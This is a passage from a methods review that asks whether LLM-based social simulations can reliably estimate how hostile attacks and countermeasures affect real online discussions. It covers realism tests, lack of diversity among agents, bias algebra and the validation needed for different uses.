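Bouleimen and colleagues point out that people mistook the artificial discussion for the real one in 39% of cases, above the 30% often associated with passing Turing's original test. But people saw the two discussions side by side, so the error rate would have to be 50%, the same as guessing, to show that they could not tell them apart.

The clues that gave the models away are more worrying for attack experiments than the success rate. Among the 58 participants who were best at spotting the human discussion, 49% mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, 21% mentioned formality, 19% too much agreement or too little personality, and 14% politeness. These are close to the qualities that sentiment, toxicity and extremity scores are supposed to measure, so a simulated thread can pass for a human one and still get a different score.

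The study also tested whether simulated discussions look real, but not whether they change under attack as real ones do. Researchers could usefully extend it by taking real threads from before and after a wave of hostile comments, generating simulated versions, and having the same graders assess both.

### The case for simulation, and for relative comparisons

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case in favour. Its best evidence comes from 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across these experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another project, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the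 participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

This impressive result makes it hard to dismiss simulated reactions as fiction. But a simulation can correctly predict which treatments have larger effects and still get the size of those effects wrong. If real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points came out as 2, 4 and 6 in the simulation, the correlation would be perfect, yet every prediction would be double the real effect. The evidence also concerns individual answers. In a network, each answer becomes part of another user's prompt, so small errors could build up.

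Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five problems with using language models to simulate people: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, accurate answers reached in unhumanlike ways, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. The first appears in a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus a bonus of 20 if their number is one below their opponent's. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

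A lack of diversity among agents could badly distort an attack experiment. If in reality one person in twenty is easily radicalised and the rest are immune, near-identical simulated agents will still tend to all resist or all give way. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulations may miss conditions such as extreme individual bias, and urges researchers to limit their claims accordingly.

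A common defence is that simulations can get differences right even when they get levels wrong. Lin and colleagues' argument about bias in the grader is one version of it. The same reasoning applies to bias in the agents, and a little algebra shows what it requires:

simulated effect = real effect + (bias with attackers − bias without attackers)

The part in brackets is zero only if the attack leaves the bias unchanged. The table gives invented sentiment scores.

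| | No attackers | Attackers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 47 | −3 |
| Agents who are always 10 points more positive | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Agents who are also quicker to copy hostility | 60 | 52 | −8 |

The agents in the second row are unrealistically cheerful, but simulations with them still estimate the attack's effect correctly. With the agents in the third row, the simulated effect is nearly three times the real one, because these agents differ from people in the way that the attack exploits.

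A simulation can also underestimate an effect. Companies train their models to avoid abusive language, so an attack that raised people's toxicity score by 10 points might raise the agents' by only 2. The small increase in toxicity in Lin and colleagues' experiment could therefore be an underestimate, even if the fall in sentiment is an overestimate.

A more modest version of the defence is that a simulation can show which of two countermeasures works better, even if it can't show by how much. Such rankings are more reliable than effect sizes, but they can be wrong for the same reason. For example, evidence-based replies might reduce hostility among people by 2 points, and hiding like counts might reduce it by 3. If the simulated agents are unusually receptive to evidence, their hostility might fall by 6 and 3 points, and a platform relying on the simulation would choose the weaker measure.

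Relative comparisons are therefore most trustworthy when the treatment has little to do with the model's known weaknesses. Comparing runs with and without malicious amplification is less trustworthy, because amplification works through apparent agreement and emotional language, and agents probably respond to both differently from people. Comparing the same five attackers in two network positions is safer, but attackers in well-connected positions reach more users, so any excess conformity will have a larger effect there.

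### Three uses with rising demands

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers need stronger audits as they move from exploring possibilities to explaining mechanisms and then to advising on policy. The practical uses of attack experiments are suggesting hypotheses, testing defences and predicting the size of an effect on people.

A simulation needs the least validation when it is only used to suggest a hypothesis. The researchers should still have a proper baseline and check that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for this kind of pilot work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. A good example is the hypothesis that angry amplification changes the tone of a discussion without changing people's positions. It is specific and somewhat surprising, and researchers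 could test it by reordering volunteers' feeds. If it is wrong, they will have spent one experiment finding out.

Stress-testing a defence requires more, though how much more depends on why the defence fails. Lin and colleagues' fact-checker came too late for the attack, and a real platform with the same timing would share that weakness, whoever its users were. If a defence fails because simulated users ignore its messages, it might still work on people. Success is harder to interpret than failure because people may respond differently from simulated users. Calming agents who were told to mirror others is an easy test, so a defence's designers would need evidence that people respond to it similarly before claiming that it would work on a platform.

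Predicting the size of an effect requires all five premises, and comparing two simulated networks is not enough to establish them. The most convincing test would be to simulate a field experiment before its results are known and then compare the simulated and real results. The simulation should come first because, as Larooij and Törnberg warn, a model may reproduce findings from studies in its training data. It would have to predict several outcomes, such as what people write, what they share and how they feel about the other side, because Michailidis and colleagues found that personas which matched people on one measure could be badly wrong on another. It would also have to predict the unattacked group's outcomes correctly, because errors in the two groups could otherwise cancel and produce the right effect by chance.
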